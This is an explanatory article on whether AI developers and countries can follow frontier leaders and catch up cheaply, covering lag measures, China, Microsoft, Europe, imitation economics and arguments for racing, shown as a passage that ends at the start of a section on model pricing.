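# Following or racing in frontier AI: whether latecomers can wait for leaders' breakthroughs and catch up

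## What it means to lead or follow in AI

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, spending billions of dollars a year, and so far other developers have usually matched each new ability within a year. People in companies and governments disagree about whether this means developers don't need to race. Some think they don't, because the leaders' discoveries will spread and a rival that waits can reproduce them for less. Others think a lead at the right moment will be impossible to close.

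The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A leader is a developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it that builds its own models. A government that only buys access to foreign models is a customer rather than a follower. Fast following is the strategy of letting others make breakthroughs and reproducing them soon after at lower cost.

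As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead. Parekh reported in late November that their best public models were tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (*AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, 2026). Google is also at or near the frontier, and its models hold the top three places in a weekly ranking by users' votes (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). China's laboratories are some months behind. Their strongest model on another index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

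### Lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the frontier. The lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on a given date. The lag can hold steady for years while the capability gap grows.

One measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. If a leader and a follower both improve at that rate, a follower eight months behind is two doublings behind. When the leader's time horizon is eight hours, the follower's is two hours.

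| Date | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 2 hours | 8 months | 6 hours |
| One year later | 64 hours | 16 hours | 8 months | 48 hours |
| Two years later | 512 hours | 128 hours | 8 months | 384 hours |

The follower's lag stays constant, but the gap in the length of project the models can carry out grows from less than a working day to nearly ten working weeks. By the end, the leader's models can carry out a three-month project, while the follower's can carry out one of about three weeks.

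The ratio between the two stays at four to one, so the gap is constant when measured as a ratio. If progress speeds up, the ratio grows. With a doubling every two months, the same eight-month lag contains four doublings, and the ratio becomes sixteen to one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) works through an illustrative scenario with this kind of acceleration, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of that distance and about 3 for the second. By Gan's formula, a follower who always trails by three months is about 4 percent of the whole distance behind in month three and about half of it behind when the leader finishes.

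In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. An American model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the frontier had since risen to 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore about three and a half months or nine points behind, and a commentator can make it sound close or distant by choosing which figure to report.

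### Looking back and looking forward

The lag defined above is backward-looking. It measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A planner usually needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In the example, the backward-looking lag is eight months at the start. The forward-looking lag is also eight months if the follower keeps doubling every four months, but it is twelve if each doubling takes six months and six if each takes three. Anyone with dated test scores can estimate the backward-looking lag, but forecasting the forward-looking lag requires guesses about the follower's chips, its staff and the help it gets from the leader.

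When a leader jumps ahead, the capability gap and the forward-looking lag grow at once, but the backward-looking lag does not change that day, because the leader had already passed the follower's level. For example, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months by placing it between two OpenAI models. Anthropic had by then launched a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but this did not affect the estimate. The trend of Chinese models pointed to a match for Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, and Moonshot's own steeper trend pointed to December 2026, between eight and nine months after. Both projections rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on straight trend lines, so their margins of error are wide.

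Two things complicate any such number. First, a model's ability varies by task. Kimi K3 was comparable with the American frontier in coding, according to scaling01, but it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. Second, the dates are uncertain because outsiders see a model only when its developer releases it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the launch, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured American lead to allow for models that the companies keep to themselves.

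The other complication is the distinction Gan draws between the lag and catch-up time, which is how long a leader could stand still and remain ahead. It matters most to anyone thinking of slowing down. In his scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader who has stopped, because the follower gets much of its speed by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. The figures are illustrative assumptions, but the distinction holds wherever followers learn from leaders.

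### What goes into a model, and what a follower can copy

A large model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers set these numbers in two stages.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a huge amount of text and code. At each point the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Parekh compares this to a guessing game in which a better model is less often surprised. After many guesses the model has learned grammar, facts and patterns of argument, but it still only predicts text.

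Post-training turns a pre-trained model into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then sets it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass its tests, and strengthens whatever led to success. This kind of training also produces models that reason at length before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it as unlocking pre-trained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. Post-training was once a small final step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026.

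Both stages consume compute, data and research ideas, and a follower can copy some of these far more easily than others. Compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models, is the hardest to copy because a follower has to buy, rent or smuggle the chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), combined.

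Leaders and followers draw on much the same public internet for pre-training data, but leaders get some post-training data earlier. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so Chinese laboratories also pre-train largely on Western text. Post-training needs specialised material, including simulated workplaces where models can practise. According to ChinaTalk, the leaders pay a premium for the newest sets, which suppliers often sell more widely some months later at a much lower price.

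Ideas spread most easily, through papers, staff who change jobs and the mere news that something works. A follower who already knows which ideas succeeded could in principle avoid much of what leaders spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

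Denain and Wu looked for this saving in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai and found it in at most one of them. Final runs took about 23 percent of research compute at MiniMax, which fits the theory, but only 12 percent at Z.ai, little more than at OpenAI. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they cannot settle the matter. But both followers spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so copying had not spared them the need for experiments.

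A follower can learn from a finished model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, followers get the combined result of all the inputs used to build it.

### Three kinds of follower

Followers differ in why they are behind, and so in what waiting means to them.

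China's AI laboratories belong to a rival of the United States, and both governments treat their lag as a question of national security. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes two groups of Chinese laboratories: technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so a stumble by one Chinese company sets the country back less. The Chinese laboratories are also short of money and chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. American export controls are part of the reason, so these laboratories follow at least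 partly because they are constrained, rather than by plan.

A large company may choose not to be first. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, spoke of the company deliberately staying a few months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk illustrates the reasoning with two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months, buys the same training material for a tenth of the price, gets the same results and spends the savings elsewhere. Epoch AI observes that some developers may compete on low cost instead of raw capability, and for them a lag is an ordinary business tradeoff.

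A smaller country may be unable to lead in AI even if it chooses to try. France has a serious developer in Mistral AI, but its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147. Whether Europe as a whole is unable to lead is more debatable. scaling01 thinks that Europe has the money and the talent but has shown no meaningful interest in competing seriously. In practice, a country that cannot lead has to choose between building models that trail the frontier and depending on foreign ones.

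### Three claims in one question

Whether a follower can afford to wait is really three questions, and people often answer one with evidence that bears on another.

Waiting is efficient if a follower reaches a given level of capability for less than the leader paid, and soon enough for the result to be useful. A cheap reproduction of a leader's breakthrough is direct evidence that waiting is efficient.

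Waiting is strategically safe if nothing that happens during the lag puts the follower at a permanent disadvantage. That depends on the forward-looking lag and whether it could suddenly lengthen, not on how much the follower saves by waiting. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, could cause the lag to lengthen. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on that work, so Epoch AI warns that the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently.

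Waiting is safe for the world if having followers close behind does not make a catastrophe more likely. Followers spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that any worrying ability of the strongest American models will appear in Chinese models about six months later. Followers also put pressure on the leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because slowing further would let an unrestrained rival pull ahead. A leader's safety slack is the time it can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

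A company can therefore save a lot of money by waiting and still lose its place permanently. A government's strategic safety conflicts more sharply with the world's safety. If it is a few weeks behind the frontier, it has little reason to fear permanent defeat, but the leader has almost no time to check a dangerous model before releasing it. If it is two years behind, the leader has plenty of time for those checks, but the government has far more reason to fear that it will never catch up.

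## The case for following

The case for following is that a follower can copy a breakthrough without paying for the failed attempts the leader had to fund. People have made this case for China, Microsoft and Europe, but they disagree about how far behind a follower can safely be and what it should do with the money it saves.

### China's "quiet confidence"

The best-known version of the argument for following began as a reply to an American proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. One of its commissioners said that China was already racing towards AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, found no evidence for this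 in the commission's 793-page report.

*Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts nearly all of a reply by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern was drawing on a podcast in which the physicist Steve Hsu described a recent visit to China. As Gwern retold it, Chinese science avoids daring leaps but does excellent follow-up work once it has a clear target and government orders. The people Hsu met had a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after anything important happened. Nobody wanted to risk backing a billion-dollar training run, and the country's leaders had chips, Taiwan and demographics to worry about.

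On this account, the Americans pay for the exploration, and China reproduces whatever works, scales it up cheaply and outsells the inventors. Gwern compared China's role to that of the carmaker BYD, which followed Tesla into electric cars. He also doubted that being second would hurt China much, because he thought it unclear what a winner would do with a year's lead (*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*).

Hsu then corrected the retelling. He said that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, and that China's institutions do go after big, obvious wins in a coordinated way. In the podcast he had mentioned national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power, and had said that China might not fully catch up but would not fall far behind. Gwern interpreted the Chinese mood as apathy, but Hsu was describing people who were confident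 because the work was under way.

The two accounts imply very different lags. If time horizons double every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a two-year lag is six doublings, and the leader's time horizon is 64 times the follower's. When the leader's models can do a task that takes a person eight hours, the follower's can do one that takes seven and a half minutes. A follower that far behind can hardly sell a cheaper version of the leader's product. The strategy makes commercial sense at a lag of a few months, and staying that close takes the sort of planning Hsu described.

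In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines around the world with its cheap, strong models, and some readers took this as proof that Gwern had been wrong about China. In the discussion of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, the writer of Obsolete's article replied that it was not clear DeepSeek had falsified Gwern's account. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, paid for its work, so its success is weak evidence about whether the government was racing. A fast follower should also be able to reproduce a leader's results cheaply. But DeepSeek needed months where Gwern had allowed years, which counts against his more leisurely version of following.

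### Whether Beijing is racing at all

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it.

In spring 2023 the Politburo, one of the Chinese Communist Party's highest bodies, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The Believer took this as a sign of ambition. The Skeptic replied that the party's newspaper soon defined the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task. He added that the industry ministry's projects under that heading aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

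Alibaba had just promised about $52 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. The Skeptic put this at $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The Believer blamed American export controls for China's lack of giant clusters. The Skeptic answered that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had spread them across small, often half-idle ones because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to pool them.

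ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It added that founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng do aim for AGI, so no single answer fits the whole country, and that the debate covered what China wanted but not what it could achieve.

This verdict supports only half of Gwern's account. A government that does not expect AGI soon has no reason to race for it, but it also has no reason to plan on acquiring it later. Low spending fits both a patient follower and a government focused on other things.

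Evidence from 2026 fits Hsu's version better. China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March, calls for exploring pathways towards AGI and lists general-purpose models separately, so the modest reading of the phrase is harder to defend. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is close. She also warns against judging by official language. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. It did not present this as a step towards AI that improves itself, as an American laboratory would have.

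According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), by September a senior Chinese official was calling AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and Beijing was defending its pace while Americans worried about extinction. State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. These figures are hard to reconcile with Gwern's claim that China was not putting money into AI.

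Most of this effort still goes into using AI. After a Politburo study session in April 2025, the official summary called for an "application-oriented" approach. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) takes this to mean that China is competing to spread AI through its economy instead of competing for AGI. More than a year later, officials were still focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing favours cheap open-weight models that other countries will adopt because it understands that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model.

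There are signs that following is working. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on an Alibaba model for customer service. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the plan some observers call "fast follow", which begins with catching up in chip production. It argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because the country already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing.

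That is a stronger case than the one Gwern described. China would stay a few months behind in models, close the gap in chips over a longer period and try to win in factories, phones and robots. The weak point is chips. BYD could outsell Tesla because China had the factories to make cars in enormous numbers. The AI equivalent is the computing power to run models for millions of users, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. Until that changes, China can copy a model and give it away, but it will struggle to serve it on an American scale.

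### Microsoft as a close second

Suleyman made the corporate case for following in a CNBC interview in April 2025, when Microsoft owned many AI chips but was not using them to build state-of-the-art models. NBC San Diego reported him saying that it was cheaper to wait three or six months for others to reach the frontier first, and that the delay let Microsoft concentrate on specific uses. He called this approach "off-frontier" and said the aim was to be "a very tight second". He added that building the best model in the world first would be very expensive and would duplicate work unnecessarily, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*.

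The work would have been a duplicate because Microsoft had already put about $14 billion into OpenAI and had the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), the deal also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. So Suleyman was partly presenting a contractual limit as a strategic choice. Microsoft also had an option few followers have, because it could go on selling OpenAI's models if its own fell too far behind.

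Even then, Suleyman told CNBC that it was "mission-critical" for Microsoft to become self-sufficient in AI in the long term. After a new agreement with OpenAI lifted the restrictions in late 2025, the company set up a superintelligence team under him. By June 2026 he no longer cited the cost of compute as a reason to hold back. In a keynote recorded in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he said that intelligence was now "a function of compute" and that he expected frontier models to use a thousand times more compute within a few years.

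Microsoft's first reasoning model, released that month, performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from the previous December, The Decoder (2026) reported. Microsoft had therefore caught up with another follower. Suleyman told Semafor that his team had needed only six months to match what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. He refused to use distillation and hoped to make Microsoft the cheapest company at the frontier.

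In October Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The run used 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, or some $44 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told employees the same day that Microsoft's pre-trained model was better than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train.

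This is the best evidence from a large company that arriving later is cheaper. Some of the saving may come from Microsoft's own engineering, and a pre-trained model still needs post-training, on which leaders now spend about half their compute. But a fourfold saving is large, and Microsoft achieved it without distilling anyone's model.

Microsoft no longer describes itself as content to be second. According to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Ali Farhadi, who now leads the company's superintelligence team, describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, so rivals can sell the same models. Waiting saved Microsoft a lot of money while it had a leader's models to sell, but became less attractive as that advantage weakened.

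### Europe as a second mover

In the European version, the follower hardly builds models at all. *The smart second mover*, by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, argues that Europe should stop trying to catch up in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Europe's energy costs two to three times as much as America's, planning rules make it very hard to build, and labour laws make failure expensive. The paper also questions whether model-builders will be the ones who profit. If several companies sell similar models and prices keep collapsing, the profits may go to the firms that use AI best.

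Europe has industries that could use AI, such as pharmaceuticals, cars and machinery, as well as an educated workforce and a huge market. Supporters of following compare its position to that of Germany and the United States in the nineteenth century, which were large enough to apply Britain's inventions. They want the European Union to drop many of the rules that companies must satisfy before deploying AI, offer tax breaks for using it, and pool industrial and medical data that no single company could assemble.

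By the definition used so far, this would make Europe a customer rather than a follower, and a customer depends on its suppliers. The paper also warns of this dependence. European hotels pay up to 30 percent of the bill to a booking platform, and phone companies carried data for American technology giants that kept the profits. To avoid this, the paper proposes that the European Union require common technical standards, so that any company can switch models at little cost. It cites Spotify and SAP as European companies that grew very large on platforms that others controlled.

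Their argument depends on there being several suppliers with comparable models. If one developer pulls far ahead, or a government restricts exports of the best models, being able to switch easily to a worse model helps little. They also acknowledge that European leaders would have to admit they have lost the race to the frontier, and that regulators would have to stop acting on risks before they appear. This may not be easier than building a competitive laboratory.

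### What imitation costs

Economists were measuring the advantages of copying long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first empirical study of imitation costs in 1981. It covered 48 new products from American companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating companies provided detailed estimates for the other 14.

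Mansfield later summarised the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reporting that imitators spent about 65 percent as much as innovators on average and took about 70 percent as long. These figures cover every step of legal imitation, from applied research to building a plant and starting to market the product. Costs varied widely, and for about half of the products the imitator spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the original cost.

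For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than innovating, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and outsiders cannot easily get it. Patents protected innovators less than people tend to assume. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and the typical patent added only about 11 percent to the cost of imitation.

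Mansfield later studied how fast information leaks, using data from 100 American companies. He reported in 1985 that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. The details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. A company that has learned how a product works still has to build its own, so these are the earliest points at which serious copying could begin.

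Competitors also enter new markets much sooner than they used to. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on the market before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. These figures don't measure how good the competing products were. AI developers seem to be faster still, since Z.ai needed only 3.4 months to match an American model's score in 2026.

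The older studies support the claim that copying is usually cheaper, but the typical saving is about a third, and the range is wide. Microsoft's use of a quarter of the compute would be at the favourable end of that range, although compute is only one part of the cost of developing a product.

### Races and waiting games

If copying is cheap, everyone may want to be second. In *Patents, Priority and Imitation* (1988), the economist Partha Dasgupta distinguished two situations that look similar from outside. In a race, the first to succeed takes most of the reward, so competitors hurry. In a waiting game, the others can use what the first to succeed creates, so each competitor would rather someone else went first.

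Suppose either of two laboratories could make a breakthrough for $10 billion, and the other could then copy it for $2 billion. Whether they race or wait depends on how much the leader and the follower would each gain.

| Case | Revenue of discoverer | Profit of discoverer | Revenue of copier | Profit of copier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copying | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | A loss of $1 billion | Race |
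| Fast copying | $12 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | Waiting game |

When copying is slow, the discoverer sells alone for long enough to take most of the market. When copying is fast, the two share the market equally and the copier does much better. The breakthrough is still worth making, because a profit of $2 billion is better than nothing. But each laboratory would rather wait for the other, so both may delay.

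Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987) separates two reasons for a company to innovate. One is the extra profit it makes compared with nobody innovating, and the other is the extra profit it makes compared with a rival innovating first. Easy imitation can eliminate the second reason, or even make losing more profitable than winning, while leaving the first intact. In the fast-copying example, a company that innovates makes $2 billion more than if nobody did, but $8 billion less than if a rival did it first. The innovation may therefore arrive later than it would if copying were hard.

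Real industries often mix racing and waiting. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models companies that want to enter a market before their rivals but can also learn by watching others try it. In the model, it is better at first to move early, as in a race, and later to move second. This may describe AI better than a pure race or a pure waiting game, since a few companies raced to establish themselves and those that arrive now can learn from what they did.

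The incentive to wait depends largely on costs. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* models two companies deciding when to enter an uncertain market. In the model, their behavior depends only on the ratio of the leader's entry cost to the follower's and on a measure of the value of keeping one's options open. Mansfield's average implies a cost ratio of about 1.5, and the products that were cheapest to copy had ratios above 2.5.

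Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone have announced $650 billion of spending on AI for 2026, according to Brookings, although they know that rivals will match their results within months. This suggests they expect either that they will earn enough in those months to justify the spending or that an early lead will eventually become impossible to copy.

### Growing at the leader's pace

Countries can also rely on a leader's discoveries. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled this in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017). Each country in their model chooses how generously to reward successful entrepreneurs. Large rewards encourage innovation but bring more inequality and less protection for people whose ventures fail. Innovations add to a world stock of technology that every country can use, and countries further behind gain more from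 using it.

As a result, a country with a gentler system innovates less but does not fall behind indefinitely. Its growth slows at first, and the gap widens until the extra gain from adopting the leaders' technology makes up for its weaker innovation. From then on, it grows at the leaders' rate from a lower level.

A simplified calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why. Suppose the leader's technology improves by 2 percent a year and a follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The follower settles at about 83 percent of the leader's level. At that point, a tenth of the gap equals 2 percent of the follower's own level, so it grows as fast as the leader. If it closes only a twentieth of the gap each year, it settles at about 71 percent but still grows by 2 percent a year.

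People in the following country may even be better off than those in the leading one, because they have more security and nearly as much income. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier find that this arrangement can be stable, but not every country can choose it. If the leaders also adopted the followers' gentler system, the world's stock of technology would grow more slowly, and so would every country's economy, including the followers'.

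This is the most reassuring version of following, since a country can stay behind permanently without its position getting worse. It matches the table of time horizons in the previous section, where the follower stays at a quarter of the leader's level for years, but that gap is larger. People can live well on 83 percent of a rich country's income, but it is less clear that a company can compete, or a country defend itself, with models that can only handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's models can.

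### Whether the economics carries over to AI

The parallel between AI and older industries is closest on cost. Copying an AI model can be cheaper than inventing one, but it still takes money and skill, and MiniMax and Z.ai had to do a lot of their own experimenting. Mansfield found the same in older industries. Countries that spent more on research in an industry were quicker to start making new products invented elsewhere, because their researchers could understand and adapt them.

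A government that cuts its AI research because it expects to copy the results later will lose the people who could copy them. Microsoft caught up quickly, but it had thousands of chips, a team of expert researchers and one of the largest budgets in the world.

The parallel is weaker for time, because the products in Mansfield's sample mostly stayed the same while rivals copied them, whereas leading AI models keep improving. Suppose that a leader takes ten months and $1 billion to produce each new generation of models, and that a follower can begin copying only when a generation comes out. With Mansfield's averages, the follower needs seven months and $650 million to match each generation, so it catches up three months before the next release and saves $350 million each time. That would be a good deal for many businesses, as long as the saving is worth more than the sales they lose by being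 late.

Suppose automated AI research cuts the leader's time between generations to five months, but the follower still needs seven to copy each one. If the follower copies every generation, it will finish each copy after the next generation has come out and fall two months further behind each time. It could skip generations, but then it would have to make bigger jumps with less experience. The older studies don't cover this case, because none of the innovators' products helped them invent the next one.

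Following still depends on someone going first. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company has little reason to innovate if others can copy the result for much less. In a study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and his colleagues found a median annual return of 56 percent for society but only 25 percent for the innovators. They innovated anyway, usually because they expected a good profit even after imitators appeared.

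AI companies seem to be making the same calculation, but they have months to earn their money back, while Mansfield's companies often had years. One more follower makes little difference to the leaders, so any single company or country can wait without worrying that the discoveries will stop. If enough followers sell copies at a fraction of the price, the leaders' returns will shrink and investors may become less willing to fund the next breakthrough, which would leave followers with less to copy.

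## The case for racing to be first

Leaders keep spending even though followers can copy them, and defenders of this spending give four reasons. They argue that a lead might become impossible to undo, that the best model earns the most money, that the leader sets the rules for everyone else, and that a careful company has to be at the frontier to make AI safer. Each reason requires a different kind of lead, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

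### A lead that rivals cannot undo

The strategic argument is that whoever first reached some level of AI capability would gain power that nobody could later take away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, defined as a level of advantage sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). Advocates of racing usually use milder terms. In 2024 Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" for democracies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

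The idea also took hold in the American government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials under President Biden came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever got there first dominate permanently. They concentrated on denying China advanced chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most detailed recent version of the argument. The company says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) keep doubling every four months, that lead would let American models handle tasks 8 to 64 times as long as Chinese models could.

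Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better training methods. Better models then help to build their successors and speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. A government can use a new ability in cyber-attack or drone control within weeks, before its rival has it. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It therefore expects the American lead to grow if the United States stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and deters distillation.

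Anthropic illustrates the value of a few months' lead with Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those months to break into American infrastructure. This advantage is serious but temporary, because attackers cannot use flaws that defenders have fixed. Anthropic hopes for a lead that reinforces itself by attracting allies, customers and talent, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Such a lead would fall well short of the world domination Bostrom describes.

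American officials used stronger language in the autumn. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 8 September that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter". Hours later, according to La Razón's *Estados Unidos y China elevan disputa por IA* (2026), he told an audience in Dallas that Beijing would not overtake the United States because Chinese companies only copy American advances. If that is true, the outcome he had warned about is much less likely.

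Five days later, President Trump argued that winning would itself help with AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes his view that "the risk of not being first is high".

It is less clear how a better model leads to domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that a higher test score isn't enough to produce a drone, because people still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move the equipment. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from.

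Mateusz divides the strategic argument into separate claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. AI might in principle be able to give a country a decisive advantage, but the United States might not be able to build it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile. Even if it could, racing might not be its best option once rivals react. Being much stronger has often not been enough for a country to get its way, as America's wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq showed. China also has nuclear weapons, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that many of its nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI could easily attack.

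A lead large enough to be decisive would also alarm the rival country. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The strategic argument therefore holds only if the leader could get through the period just before its advantage became decisive, when its rival would have the most reason to attack.

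### The premium for the best model

A company can profit from being first, even if its lead is temporary, if customers will pay more for the best model and there are enough of them to fund the compute to train the next one.

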